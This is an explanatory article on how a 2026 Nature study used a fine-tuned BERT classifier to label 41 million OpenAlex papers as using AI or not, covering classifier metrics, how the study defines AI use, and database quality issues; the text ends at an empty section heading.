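# How a 2026 Nature study detected AI use in 41 million scientific papers

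## What the study measured and the terms needed to follow it

*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, published in *Nature* on 14 January 2026, examines how the use of artificial intelligence (AI) has affected the natural sciences since 1980. Hao, Xu and colleagues compared research that uses AI with research that does not, across 41,298,433 papers in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. To label each paper as AI or non-AI, they gave a language model only its title and abstract.

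The study has four authors. Qianyue Hao, the first author, analysed the data and prepared the figures. The three corresponding authors, Fengli Xu, Yong Li and James Evans, launched the research and designed its outline. All four helped write the paper. Hao, Xu and Li work in electronic engineering at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Evans is a sociologist at the University of Chicago. *Using AI gives researchers a career boost* (Brown, 2026) reports that Evans also leads a team at Google that studies collective intelligence. The Nature paper declares this affiliation and states that Google had no role in the study's design or analysis, or in the decision to publish.

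The team posted a first preprint (a version made public before peer review) in December 2024. *Nature* received the manuscript on 2 January 2025 and accepted it on 14 November 2025, after review by Giovanni Colavizza, Luis Nunes Amaral, Catherine Shea and at least one anonymous referee.

### The question and the headline findings

Evans told Riddle (2026), a reporter for the US broadcaster NPR, that the project began with a remark from a colleague: AI was helping individual scientists to get ahead. Evans wondered what it was doing to science as a whole. The study therefore asks two things, whether scientists who use AI do better in their careers and whether their work, taken together, covers more or less ground. It answers yes to the first and "less" to the second, with five headline numbers:

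- Scientists who use AI publish 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who do not.
- They receive 4.84 times as many citations a year.
- They become leaders of research projects 1.37 years earlier.
- AI papers spread over a range of topics that is 4.63% smaller.
- Papers that cite the same AI paper engage with one another 22% less than papers that cite the same non-AI paper.

(The article's own wording is "3.02 times more", which a strict reader could take to mean 4.02 times as many. "Times as many" is the wording in the University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities*, and it is the natural reading.)

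Each number compares a group that the model flagged with a group that it did not. A flagged paper, which the study calls an "AI-augmented paper", is one that the model labels as using AI, rightly or wrongly.

The first three numbers compare scientists who have published a flagged paper, whom the study counts as AI users, with those who have not. The figures for output and citations cover 5,377,346 researchers, and the gap varies by field. In physics, AI users average 183 citations a year and others 51, a ratio of about 3.6, according to Physics World's *Using AI boosts scientific productivity and career prospects, finds study* (2026). For the leadership figure, the team followed 2,282,029 scientists who started out in junior roles. It treated a paper's last author as the project's leader, as is usual in these fields, and measured the time from a scientist's first paper to the first one as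 last author. It then fitted an exponential curve to those times, which gave an average of 7.33 years for AI users and 8.70 years for everyone else.

The last two numbers compare papers, and both need a definition. For the spread of topics, Hao and colleagues used a second language model, SPECTER 2.0, which turns a title and abstract into a point in a space of 768 dimensions. Papers on related subjects lie close together there. Given a sample of $n$ papers at positions $p_1, \dots, p_n$, the team computed the average position $c$ and then the distance from $c$ to the farthest paper:

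$$KE = \max_{1 \le i \le n} \lVert p_i - c \rVert$$

The team calls this distance the sample's "knowledge extent". In each field, they drew 1,000 flagged and 1,000 unflagged papers at random, computed each sample's extent, and repeated the draw 1,000 times. The 4.63% is the gap between the medians.

Follow-on engagement starts from one original paper and the $n$ papers that cite it. Those $n$ papers form $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, and in each pair the later paper could have cited the earlier one. If $k$ of the pairs contain such a citation, engagement is

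$$EG = \frac{2k}{n(n-1)}$$

Ten citing papers form 45 pairs, so nine citations among them would give an engagement of 20%. A low value means that many papers cite the same work without citing each other.

None of these quantities can be computed until every paper has a label. If the model flags a paper by mistake, the paper lands on the wrong side of the topic and engagement comparisons, and its authors may land on the wrong side of the other three. (How far such mistakes could move the findings is a separate matter. So is causation, which the authors acknowledge they cannot fully establish.)

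### Why a program had to do the labelling

One person would need about 688,000 hours to read all 41,298,433 abstracts and decide whether each paper's work used AI, or 344 years of full-time work at 2,000 hours a year. This assumes one minute per abstract, which is quick for a reader unfamiliar with the field.

The team recruited twelve people with experience in AI research to check a sample. At the same pace, those twelve would have needed almost 29 years to read the whole collection once. Having three people read each paper, as in the team's check, would take more than 1,000 person-years for the whole collection, but only about 66 hours of work for the 1,320 papers in the sample. This is why a program labels every paper and people label only enough to measure how well the program does.

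### Classifiers, language models and fine-tuning

A classifier is a program that assigns each item to a category. A spam filter, for example, assigns each email to "spam" or "not spam". The classifier in this study uses the categories "AI" and "non-AI".

One way to build such a program is to list terms such as "neural network" and flag every paper that contains one. Hao and colleagues wanted to avoid choosing the terms by hand, so they started from a language model, a program that has learned statistical patterns of language from a large body of text. They used BERT, which Google released in 2018. Google trained it on general prose, largely by having it predict hidden words. It turns a piece of text into numbers that reflect the words and their context, and a small additional layer can convert those numbers into a probability that the text belongs to a given category. BERT is much smaller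 than the models behind today's chatbots and does not hold conversations.

The original BERT model has no category for AI papers. The team added one by fine-tuning it, which means training an existing model further on examples of a single task. They gave BERT titles and abstracts, each labeled "AI" or "non-AI", and the training procedure adjusted the model's internal numbers to bring its outputs closer to the labels. The examples labeled "AI" are called positive examples, and the rest are called negative examples. A few hundred thousand examples are enough because BERT already encodes a good deal about English. The drawback is that a fine-tuned model learns whatever notion of "AI paper" the examples contain, including any mistakes in it.

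### Precision, recall, F1 and prevalence

Four measures describe how well a classifier performs. All four can be computed from an invented collection of 100 papers, in which ten actually used AI and the classifier flags twelve.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really an AI paper | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Not an AI paper | 4 | 86 | 90 |
| Total | 12 | 88 | 100 |

Prevalence is the true share of AI papers in the collection, here 10 out of 100, or 10%. It does not depend on the classifier. The share that the classifier flags is 12% in this example. The two shares are equal only when the number of papers flagged by mistake equals the number missed.

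Precision is the share of flagged papers that are AI papers, here 8 out of 12, or 67%. Recall is the share of AI papers that the classifier flags, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. Raising one usually lowers the other, because a classifier that flags more papers misses fewer AI papers but also wrongly flags more of the others.

The F1-score combines them into one number between 0 and 1. It is their harmonic mean:

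$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.67 \times 0.80}{0.67 + 0.80} \approx 0.73$$

An ordinary average would give almost the same result here, but it scores a classifier far too high when its precision and recall are far apart. For example, a classifier that flags all 100 papers has 100% recall and 10% precision, even though it does nothing to tell the papers apart. The ordinary average of the two is 55%, while the F1-score is 0.18, or 18%.

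The share of papers classified correctly can be high even if a classifier finds no AI papers. In the table that share is 94%, but a classifier that never flags anything would get 90% right, and more in a collection where AI papers are rarer. F1 avoids this problem because it does not count the 86 papers that the classifier correctly did not flag.

F1 also has a weakness, because very different classifiers can have the same score. Hao and colleagues report an F1-score of 0.875 in their check against human experts. Precision and recall of 87.5% each would produce that score, but so would 100% recall with 78% precision, or the reverse. These results would mean quite different things for anyone using the labels.

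Prevalence also matters because it affects precision. The invented classifier finds 80% of AI papers and wrongly flags 4 in every 90 of the others. In a set of 1,000 papers of which only 10 used AI, it would find 8 of the 10 and wrongly flag 44 of the other 990. Precision would drop from 67% to 15%, and F1 from 0.73 to 0.26, although the classifier is unchanged. Precision and F1 scores from a test sample therefore apply to a whole collection only if AI papers are about equally common in both.

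### The procedure in five steps

1. The team selected the papers. It started from OpenAlex, an open database that held 265.7 million research papers in March 2025, and kept papers in English from journals and conferences in the six natural sciences, published from 1980 to 2025.
2. It fine-tuned BERT on a first, rough set of examples. The positive examples were papers from eight well-known AI journals and conferences, and the negative examples were a random 1% of the other papers in the six sciences. One copy of BERT learned from titles and another from abstracts, and the team averaged their outputs.
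3. It used this first model to look for further journals and conferences that publish mostly AI work, built a second and more careful set of examples from them, and fine-tuned the model again.
4. It ran the resulting classifier over all 41,298,433 papers.
5. It compared the classifier's labels with those of the twelve human experts on the sample of 1,320 papers.

The choice of journals and conferences in step 2 affects what counts as "using AI", because the model learns the category from them and not from a written definition. The category is broad. The methods that appear most often in flagged papers include neural networks and large language models, but also support vector machines and principal component analysis, two statistical techniques that long predate chatbots.

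The classifier flagged 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the collection, leaving 40,987,476 unflagged papers for comparison. Like the 12% in the invented example, 0.75% is the share that the classifier flagged. The true prevalence, which was 10% in the example, could be higher or lower than 0.75% here.

A second team has since used the same classifier in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026). The team collected 848,750 papers by the scientists who took part in its research and relied mainly on the classifier to work out what proportion of each scientist's papers involved AI.

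## Deciding what counts as AI use

Hao and colleagues give no written rule for deciding whether a paper uses AI. Their Methods section explains how they trained and tested the classifier, but it does not list the techniques that qualify, set a minimum amount of AI or explain how to treat borderline cases. Their wording varies too. They refer to "AI-augmented" research, to papers "using AI methods", to the probability that a paper "involves AI-assistance" and, when describing the experts' task, to "an AI paper". These phrases can cover different sets of papers. An article about the ethics of medical chatbots, for example, is arguably an AI paper, but its authors may not have used any AI method.

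Readers therefore have to infer the definition. In practice, the classifier labels a paper as AI if its title and abstract resemble those in the AI journals and conferences that supplied the classifier's positive examples.

The experts who checked the labels used their own definition of an AI paper. The team asked them whether each paper was an AI paper, without showing them the classifier's answer. All twelve had a background in electrical engineering and computer science (one combined it with physics and another with biology) and between two and eight years of experience with AI. They agreed closely, with an average Fleiss' kappa of 0.964. This statistic measures agreement among several raters beyond what chance would produce, and 1 is perfect agreement. The experts therefore had much the same idea of what an AI paper is, but the kappa does not show what that idea was, or whether a group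 of statisticians or physicians would have classified the papers the same way.

### What the flagged papers used

The best evidence about the study's implied definition of AI use is the lists of methods in its supplement. The team extracted phrases from the abstracts of flagged papers, counted those related to specific AI techniques, and listed up to ten of the most frequent for each period. The table shows the top three for all six sciences combined and the ranks of four methods relevant to the argument below. A dash means the method was not in the top ten.

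| Period | Three most frequent methods | Principal component analysis | Markov chain Monte Carlo | Logistic regression | Large language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980–1990 | Expert systems, neural networks, knowledge bases | 5 | – | 8 | – |
| 1991–2000 | Neural networks, principal component analysis, expert systems | 2 | 10 | – | – |
| 2001–2005 | Neural networks, support vector machines, principal component analysis | 3 | 6 | – | – |
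| 2006–2010 | Support vector machines, neural networks, principal component analysis | 3 | 6 | – | – |
| 2011–2015 | Support vector machines, neural networks, principal component analysis | 3 | 4 | – | – |
| 2016–2020 | Convolutional networks, support vector machines, random forests | 4 | – | – | – |
| 2021–2022 | Convolutional networks, support vector machines, random forests | 10 | – | – | – |
| 2023 | Convolutional networks, support vector machines, random forests | – | – | – | 6 |
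| 2024 | Convolutional networks, support vector machines, random forests | – | – | 10 | 4 |
| 2025 | Convolutional networks, support vector machines, large language models | – | – | 10 | 3 |

The methods differ a great deal in how they work:

- An expert system applies if-then rules collected from specialists. A knowledge base is the store of facts and rules that it draws on.
- A neural network consists of layers of simple connected units. Training adjusts the strength of the connections until the outputs fit a set of examples.
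- A support vector machine learns from labelled examples to separate two classes by the widest possible margin.
- Principal component analysis condenses many correlated measurements into a few new variables that keep most of the variation.
- A convolutional network is a neural network that passes small filters over an image to pick out edges and textures, then larger shapes.
- A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, each trained on a different random selection of the data.
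- A large language model, the kind behind today's chatbots, can write text as well as analyse it.
- Logistic regression estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a patient has a stroke, from several variables.
- Markov chain Monte Carlo draws a long series of random samples to approximate a probability distribution that is too complicated to calculate directly.

Many scientists would call the last two statistics, and the lists for single sciences go further in that direction. Logistic regression ranks first in chemistry for 1980–1990, and ordinary linear regression, which fits a straight line to data, appears in chemistry for 2001–2005 and in geology for 2025. (The earliest lists rest on very few papers, and some contain only two or three methods.)

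Large language models also rose unevenly across fields. In materials science, they ranked third in 2023 and second in 2024 and 2025. In biology, they were outside the top ten in 2023 but ranked third in 2024. In chemistry and geology, they did not enter the top ten until 2025, when they ranked sixth.

A method's appearance on a list does not show that the classifier flagged papers because they named it. Logistic regression is a routine tool in medical research, and the collection contains 24,315,342 papers in medicine. If the classifier flagged every abstract that named the technique, it would probably have flagged far more than 310,957 papers. It may have flagged some abstracts for another reason, such as a comparison of logistic regression with a neural network.

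### The three eras

Hao and colleagues divide the 45 years they study into three eras. The machine-learning era runs from 1980 to 2014. They chose 1980 because landmark work appeared that decade, such as papers on back-propagation, which trains a neural network by tracing its errors back through the layers. The deep-learning era runs from 2015 to 2022 and begins with ResNet, a design that allowed researchers to train networks with far more layers than before. The generative era starts in 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT.

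The boundary between the machine-learning and deep-learning eras is inconsistent around 2015. The method lists put 2015 in the machine-learning era, and *AI has supercharged scientists—but may have shrunk science*, a news story in the journal *Science* (Zhao, 2026), also starts the deep-learning era in 2016. The one-year difference has little effect on the overall results, but anyone reproducing a figure for a single era needs to know which boundary applies.

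The eras group papers by date, not by the kind of AI they use. A 2024 paper that uses a support vector machine belongs to the generative era, although the technique is decades old. Such papers are common, and the table shows that convolutional networks and support vector machines still hold the top two places in every year from 2023 on.

### Statistics or AI

The study's example of a correctly flagged paper from the machine-learning era is *Consistent resting-state networks across healthy subjects*, which Jessica Damoiseaux and colleagues published in *PNAS* in 2006. They scanned the brains of healthy people at rest and used independent component analysis to look for regions whose activity rises and falls together. This technique splits a mixture of signals into sources that are as statistically independent as possible. It can also separate the voices of several people talking at once, given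 recordings from several microphones.

Hao and colleagues examined the classifier's "attention" weights for this paper. These weights give some indication of which words influence the output, and the weight for "independent component analysis" was high. They present this as evidence that the classifier interprets such papers correctly, so they must regard the technique as AI.

Independent component analysis could reasonably count as AI, because it finds structure in data without anyone specifying that structure in advance, and machine-learning courses often teach it as unsupervised learning. But a brain-imaging researcher could just as well call it signal processing, and might not expect to be counted as an AI adopter for using it. If it qualifies, it is hard to exclude principal component analysis, which Karl Pearson described in 1901, half a century before anyone used the term "artificial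 intelligence".

One possible dividing line is the purpose of the analysis. Suppose researchers report in one abstract that smoking doubled the odds of a stroke, according to a logistic regression, and in another that they trained a logistic regression classifier on hospital records to predict which patients would have a stroke. The calculation is nearly identical, but most people would call the first statistics and many would call the second machine learning. The second abstract also contains words such as "trained" and "classifier", which are common in AI journals, so the model seems more likely to flag it. If this is right, the label depends partly on the vocabulary of the author's field.

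### Using AI, building it or writing about it

Hao and colleagues wanted to study science that uses AI and to leave out work on AI itself, which is why they excluded computer science and mathematics. That excludes whole fields, and it does not remove a biology or chemistry paper whose authors built a new AI system. The study's other three examples of correct flags are all papers of that kind:

- a 2018 paper in *Nature* on planning chemical syntheses with deep neural networks
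- the 2021 *Nature* paper on AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins
- a 2023 paper in *Science* on predicting protein structure with a language model

AlphaFold and a hypothetical paper that uses it both count as AI-augmented if the classifier flags them. In the hypothetical paper, researchers use one of AlphaFold's predicted structures to choose a site on a protein, then test in the laboratory whether a drug binds there. The AlphaFold team developed a method that thousands of others could use, while these researchers used an existing method to answer a question about one protein. The two papers might well have very different citation records.

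A written rule does not necessarily solve this problem. *Bridging AI and Science* (2024) used a language model to answer two true-or-false questions about each paper: whether it addressed a scientific problem and whether it used an AI method. The researchers compared the model's answers with those of two trained annotators, who followed a written codebook, on 50 papers from scientific journals and 50 from AI conferences. The F1-score for the conference papers was only 0.647, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of telling problems in computer science from problems in the other sciences.

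Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2025), in *Tracking AI's Scientific Anatomy*, classify AI papers by the role AI plays in them. Their framework, built on OpenAI's large language model GPT-4 and SciBERT, a version of BERT trained on scientific text, distinguishes four modes: Foundational, Adaptation, Tool and Discussion. The modes range from theoretical advances through practical applications to critical analysis. Ding and colleagues use them to follow trends over time, by field and by country.

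The Nature study has one label for papers that a natural reading of these names would sort into four groups. A new general-purpose learning algorithm would be Foundational, and a network redesigned for protein structures would be Adaptation. The brain-imaging study by Damoiseaux and colleagues and the invented drug experiment would both be Tool papers. An invented survey of 400 radiologists about their attitudes to AI would be Discussion, because it needed only a questionnaire and some percentages, and AI did not augment the research in any ordinary sense.

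*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that the classifier flags papers in which AI is only the subject. The team, the second to use the classifier, had Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash label each paper by whether its title and abstract involved AI or machine learning. They treated the classifier's labels as correct and found that Gemini gave the same label to 80.0% of the papers the classifier had labelled as AI.

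Bao and colleagues looked at the remaining 20% and found that most of the disagreement came from the definition. Gemini counted a paper only if its authors used AI as a method, whereas the classifier also counted papers about AI, such as one on how to regulate a society of humans and AI. Bao and colleagues kept the classifier's broader labels because they wanted to measure scientists' exposure to AI, which includes writing about it. That reasoning does not apply to the Nature study, which examines what happens when scientists use AI as a tool.

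If the same 80% applied to the Nature study, about 248,800 of its 310,957 flagged papers would remain, or 0.60% of the collection instead of 0.75%. This is only a rough guide, for several reasons. Bao and colleagues tested papers by a different group of scientists, including social scientists, and the definition does not account for every disagreement. Gemini must also have labelled some papers as AI that the classifier had not, so a full recount with Gemini would reduce the total by less than 20%. (The two methods agreed on 98.80% of papers overall. If the other 1.2% were all papers that only the classifier flagged, Gemini's precision on non-AI papers would be about 98.7%, but Bao and colleagues report more than 99%.)

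Counting only what Ding and colleagues call Tool papers would remove more of the flagged papers than Gemini did. Gemini's rule excludes Discussion papers but keeps any paper that uses AI as a method, which would presumably include most Adaptation papers. A strict Tool count would exclude AlphaFold, for example, which Gemini's rule would keep.

The gap between use and discussion has probably widened since 2023, because ChatGPT prompted so much commentary. In medicine, large language models ranked third among the methods in flagged papers in both 2024 and 2025. A count of phrases cannot distinguish between a team that used such a model to extract diagnoses from patient records and a team that asked whether medical students should be allowed to use one.

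### Incidental use and help with writing

Some papers use AI only as a minor tool. Suppose researchers test a drug for lung scarring in 300 patients. Their abstract covers survival and side effects, and one sentence mentions that a convolutional network measured the scarring on the patients' scans. In another paper, engineers test how accurately the same network measures scarring. AI is central to the engineers' paper, but in the drug trial a radiologist could have measured the scarring by hand.

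The study has no category for partial use, so the drug trial is either an AI paper or not. The experts also had to choose between yes and no. The classifier produces a probability between 0 and 1, but this reflects how strongly the text resembles its positive examples, not how much of the research depended on AI.

The study usually misses AI help with writing. A chemist may run an experiment without AI and then ask ChatGPT to improve the English of the manuscript. The title and abstract will normally mention only the chemistry, so the paper will count as non-AI. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they miss AI use that authors do not mention. They never settle whether help with writing should count, and their introduction includes it among the growing uses of AI in science. The study leaves out such help because the classifier reads only titles and abstracts.

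Excluding help with writing makes sense for some purposes. Better English might help a chemist publish more, but it is unlikely to change which molecules they study, whereas a model that predicts chemical reactions could. In a study of productivity, however, the exclusion could be a serious gap, because help with writing may be one of the most important uses of AI.

### The case for a broad definition and for a narrow one

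A broad definition of AI can be applied consistently across the whole period. In 1985 an expert system was a typical example of AI, and a definition based on today's systems would exclude it along with nearly all other AI from that decade. The career analysis also requires many years of data, because junior scientists take 7 to 9 years on average to lead a project. Hao and colleagues therefore could not repeat it using only papers from 2023 onward. They repeated the comparisons of citations, topics and engagement on the 4,797,614 papers from the generative era, and report results consistent with those for the whole period.

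The drawback is that "AI" has referred to different technologies over time. Expert systems, principal component analysis and large language models do different jobs and require different skills. Someone who used principal component analysis in 1998 probably had a large dataset and some training in statistics, either of which might help explain a successful career. An average across users of all these methods is hard to apply to a laboratory deciding whether to pay for a chatbot. Castro Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026) write in *When AI meets science* that AI's overall impact on science depends on how widely scholars adopt it and how they use it.

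*The Rapid Growth of AI Foundation Model* (2025) uses a much narrower, explicit definition. It tracks only foundation models, meaning pretrained models that take substantial data, computing power and expertise to develop but that others can adapt efficiently. This makes the group of papers more uniform, but it excludes support vector machines and principal component analysis, and with them most of the history that the Nature study covers.

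A study could also flag papers broadly and report results separately for each type of method or each of the four modes. Hao and colleagues report results by scientific field and by era. Neither breakdown isolates large language models, because many papers from the generative era use older techniques.

Some articles about the study could leave readers with too narrow an idea of what it counts as AI. Zhao begins with ChatGPT and the familiar warning that someone using AI might take your job, then explains that the study covers any type of AI, back to early machine learning. Chemistry World's *AI research tools benefit individual scientists but may slow scientific progress* opens with the findings about researchers who use AI tools, then names help with scientific writing among the things such tools can do. A reader who stops after the first few lines of either article could easily think that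 ChatGPT triples a scientist's output, though neither claims that the results are about chatbots. Brown is closer to the method lists, describing a first era in which "statistical models assisted specific analytical tasks".

About 88% of the papers in the collection appeared before 2023. The study counts a scientist as an AI user even if their only flagged paper is a principal component analysis from 1998. It will normally miss a scientist who has relied on ChatGPT every day since 2023 but never mentioned AI in a title or abstract.

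## Selecting 41.3 million papers from OpenAlex

OpenAlex is a free database of scholarly works. Each record includes a work's title, authors, source and date, and often its abstract and references. Borrego and Urbano (2025), in *OpenAlex*, trace its origins to Microsoft Academic, a search service that Microsoft launched in 2009 to compete with Google Scholar. In May 2021, Microsoft announced it would retire the service. The nonprofit OurResearch launched OpenAlex as a replacement in early 2022. OpenAlex took part of its data and design from the Microsoft Academic Graph, the dataset behind the old service.

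Another key source is Crossref, a nonprofit that registers DOIs, which are permanent identifiers for articles. Publishers send Crossref details of their publications, and Crossref does not clean or correct them. If a publisher leaves out the abstract, OpenAlex may well lack it too.

### From 265.7 million records to 41.3 million

Hao and colleagues started from the 265.7 million records that OpenAlex held in March 2025. They selected 66,117,158 English-language papers published in journals or conferences from 1980 to 2025, and removed papers with incomplete titles or abstracts. They then kept only the papers in six disciplines, which left 41,298,433. This collection is smaller than the one in their 2024 preprint.

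It is unclear whether the team counted the 66.1 million papers before or after removing incomplete records. If they counted before, some of the 24.8 million papers lost at the next step had no usable abstract, and the rest were in other disciplines. The Methods section also does not define "incomplete", so anyone repeating the selection would have to guess what it means and when the team removed those records.

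The last year, 2025, is also incomplete. The growth analysis uses 543 monthly observations, the number of months from January 1980 to March 2025.

| Discipline | Papers | Share of the collection |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 24,315,342 | 58.9% |
| Biology | 18,392,040 | 44.5% |
| Physics | 5,138,488 | 12.4% |
| Materials science | 4,755,717 | 11.5% |
| Chemistry | 4,209,771 | 10.2% |
| Geology | 2,380,666 | 5.8% |
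| Sum of the six counts | 59,192,024 | 143.3% |
| Distinct papers | 41,298,433 | 100% |

The six counts add up to about 59.2 million because a paper can belong to several disciplines. The average is 1.43 disciplines per paper.

### How a paper gets its disciplines

Each paper's disciplines come from its topic tags. Software compares the paper's title and abstract with the titles of Wikipedia articles and attaches those that are similar enough as tags. Most papers have several. The tags form a hierarchy, and Hao and colleagues traced each one up to one or more of 19 broad disciplines from the Microsoft Academic Graph.

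Suppose a paper describes a drug that blocks an enzyme in lung tumours. Its tags might include "lung cancer", "enzyme inhibitor" and "gene expression", which could fall under medicine, chemistry and biology. The paper would count once in the 41.3 million but appear in the results for all three disciplines.

Medicine and biology together have 42.7 million entries, but the whole collection has only 41.3 million papers, so at least 1.4 million papers must belong to both. The true number is probably much higher. Hao and colleagues report that several findings hold in all six disciplines, but because the disciplines share papers, this is weaker evidence than the same result in six separate sets of papers would be.

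The tags themselves have changed since OpenAlex began. The study's description fits the original classification, called Concepts, which OpenAlex was already replacing with a new one, called Topics, according to *Evaluating the Linguistic Coverage of OpenAlex* (2024). The new system also takes a paper's source and references into account. Borrego and Urbano explain that it gives each work one main topic, which belongs to one field. A researcher who selected papers by main topic would therefore put each paper in a single discipline and get quite different counts. (The study's supplement also uses labels such as "Radiology, Nuclear Medicine and Imaging", which look like the newer system, so the team may have used both.)

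### Does leaving out computer science and mathematics work?

Hao and colleagues left out computer science and mathematics, where most new AI methods appear, to exclude work on AI itself. To keep the focus on the natural sciences, they also left out art, business, economics, history, philosophy, political science, psychology and sociology. They give no specific reason for omitting engineering, environmental science and geography, the other three of the 13 disciplines they did not select.

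A study can exclude computer science either by removing every paper with a computer-science tag or by selecting papers by their natural-science tags and ignoring any other tags. The second method includes a paper from an AI conference if the software has also tagged it as, say, physics. A paper on simulated annealing, an optimisation method named after the slow cooling of metal, could plausibly get such a tag without containing any physics.

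The team appears to have used the second way. The best evidence is its training data, which included 26,165 positive examples from the eight well-known AI journals and conferences in the first round, and 31,311 from a revised list of AI venues in the second. In both rounds, the team took only papers that belonged to the six natural sciences, so tens of thousands of papers from AI venues had passed the discipline filter.

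If all 31,311 papers are in the final collection and the classifier flagged every one, they would make up 10.1% of the 310,957 flagged papers. The classifier probably flagged most of them, since its training used 90% of them as examples of AI papers. Removing all 31,311 would leave about 279,600 flagged papers, or 0.68% of the collection.

This is a rough estimate of how much AI development the study includes. It could be too high, because the second round added every venue with "machine learning" or "artificial intelligence" in its name. A journal about artificial intelligence in medicine would qualify, even though many of its papers would be the kind the study was designed to find. A stricter count, using only the 26,165 papers from the eight general venues, gives 8.4% of flagged papers. The true share could also be above 10%, because researchers publish new AI methods in venues that are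 not on either list.

The supplement also shows that papers with a computer-science tag could still be included. "Artificial Intelligence", "Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition" and "Computational Theory and Mathematics" are among the most common topics in the papers that Hao and colleagues flagged. Some of these tags are to be expected, since a paper that trains a neural network to find tumours on scans belongs to both medicine and computer vision. Removing every such paper would take out much of the science that the study set out to examine. Excluding papers from general AI venues would have been a more precise way to keep out AI development.

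### Missing abstracts

The study excludes papers without a usable abstract, whether or not they used AI. Borrego and Urbano found that 40% of the works in OpenAlex (107.3 million of 271.3 million) had no abstract in November 2025. *Tracing the Flow of Knowledge From Science to Technology Using Deep Learning* (2025) reports that 45.5% of works in the May 2024 release had no English abstract. Both figures include items such as tables of contents and advertisements, which never had abstracts, so the share for research papers is presumably lower.

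Many abstracts are missing because publishers don't supply them. According to Crossref's *i4oa hall of fame 2023 edition*, Wiley had supplied abstracts for 77% of its recent journal articles by the end of 2023. Springer Nature supplied them only for open-access articles, which anyone can read for free, and Elsevier and Taylor & Francis supplied none.

OpenAlex got some of these abstracts from other sources but later removed many of them. In *Springer-Nature journals missing abstracts?*, an April 2023 post on the OpenAlex user forum, Augustyn reported that most papers in Springer Nature journals, including *Nature*, were missing abstracts that earlier releases had included. A reply confirmed that OpenAlex had had to remove quite a few. Abstracts of Elsevier's subscription-only articles disappeared in November 2024, according to *More open abstracts?*. Library Learning Space (2025) reports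 that abstracts remained for 22.5% of Elsevier articles from 2022 to 2024.

Both removals happened before March 2025. If the team took its abstracts from that month's data, the collection contains few subscription-only papers from two of the world's largest scientific publishers.

Missing abstracts can only lower the number of flagged papers, but they can move the percentage either way. A hypothetical field has 500 open-access papers, 20 of which used AI, and 500 subscription-only papers, 10 of which did. A perfect classifier would flag 30 of the 1,000 papers, or 3%. Without the subscription-only abstracts, it would flag 20 of 500, or 4%.

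In the real data, the removals probably pushed the percentage in both directions. Open access was rare in the 1980s and 1990s, so the removals probably took out a larger share of old papers than of new ones. Because AI is more common in new papers, this would raise the overall percentage. But Borrego and Urbano cite a finding that IEEE, a large publisher of engineering and computing research, deposited no abstracts with Crossref in 2023 or 2024. IEEE publishes a great deal of applied AI, and losing those papers would lower the percentage. The removals therefore make the total of 310,957 too low, but the 0.75% could be too high or too low.

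### Wrong languages, document types and topics

Language labels are a smaller problem. Mongeon, Hare and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Document Type, Language, Publication Year, and Author Count Discrepancies*, compared OpenAlex with Web of Science, a commercial database that selects journals more strictly. Among 5.9 million articles and reviews that appear in both, the languages disagreed in only 0.6% of cases. OpenAlex labelled 12,445 papers as English that Web of Science assigned to another language, and OpenAlex was wrong in 94% of the 330 checked by hand. Web of Science labelled 20,211 papers as English that OpenAlex assigned to another language, and about half of those checked were in English.

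These papers come from 2021 to 2023 and from journals that Web of Science covers, so the error rate for the whole of OpenAlex may be higher. Mongeon and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that about 7% of articles were wrongly labeled as English. One cause is that OpenAlex detects the language from the title and abstract, and many journals print an English abstract with an article in another language. This does little harm here because the classifier also uses only the title and abstract. Such papers slightly raise the number of flagged papers, while English papers wrongly labeled as another language are excluded, which lowers it.

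Document types are much less reliable. In the same comparison, Mongeon and colleagues found that 303,582 of 6.6 million records were classed as articles or reviews by OpenAlex but not by Web of Science. They checked 645 of these by hand, and OpenAlex was wrong in 93.5% of cases. More than half of the 303,582 were editorial material, and most of the others were book reviews, letters and corrections. *Presenting a classifier to detect research contributions in OpenAlex* (2025) also reports many abstracts, case reports and book reviews among the supposed journal articles. Borrego and Urbano searched for titles containing "new editor in chief" and found that OpenAlex classed 74% of the 1,751 results as articles.

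These errors tend to raise the number of flagged papers. The classifier also flags papers that only discuss AI, as many recent editorials do. The percentage of papers flagged rises only if the classifier flags such pieces more often than research papers, which seems likely since 2023 but less so for earlier decades. Requiring an abstract probably removes most editorials and corrections, since few have one.

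Hao and colleagues tested whether reviews, editorials and similar pieces affect their citation results. They kept only records that OpenAlex labels as articles, then excluded papers from review journals and papers with "review" or "survey" in the title. This removed 9.26% of the 27,405,011 papers with intact reference records. Among the rest, papers flagged for AI use still received more citations than the others. However, an editorial that OpenAlex mislabels as an article would have stayed in the sample.

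Errors in topic tags can raise or lower the number of flagged papers. Borrego and Urbano give the example of an article on the regulation of animal cruelty in China that has no topic related to law. A similar error could leave a paper on detecting tumours with only computer-science tags, which would exclude it and lower the number. A stray physics tag on a paper from an AI conference would raise it. The training data show that stray tags could account for thousands of flagged papers, but there is no comparable figure for missing tags.

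### Duplicate records and missing references

OpenAlex sometimes has two records for one paper, which can affect the study's results even when every label is right. Borrego and Urbano give the example of a *Nature* article that has a second record under PubMed, an index of medical literature. The PubMed record shows 66,550 citations and the *Nature* record shows 3,729. If both records of a flagged paper passed the filters, the study would count the paper twice. The percentage of flagged papers would change little unless duplicates were more common among AI papers.

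OpenAlex can also have several profiles for the same author. Borrego and Urbano found the publications of the Nobel-winning economist Claudia Goldin spread over three profiles. Hao and colleagues use OpenAlex's author profiles to follow scientists' careers. If a scientist has one profile with 40 papers and another with three, the larger one is more likely to include a paper flagged as using AI. If only the larger one does, the study would count the scientist as two people, a productive AI user and an unproductive non-user, which would exaggerate the difference between the two groups.

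References are missing from 64% of OpenAlex's records, though many of those records are not research papers. The team compared citations to papers using the 27.4 million that had intact reference records, about two-thirds of the 41.3 million selected.

### Repeating the analysis on Web of Science papers

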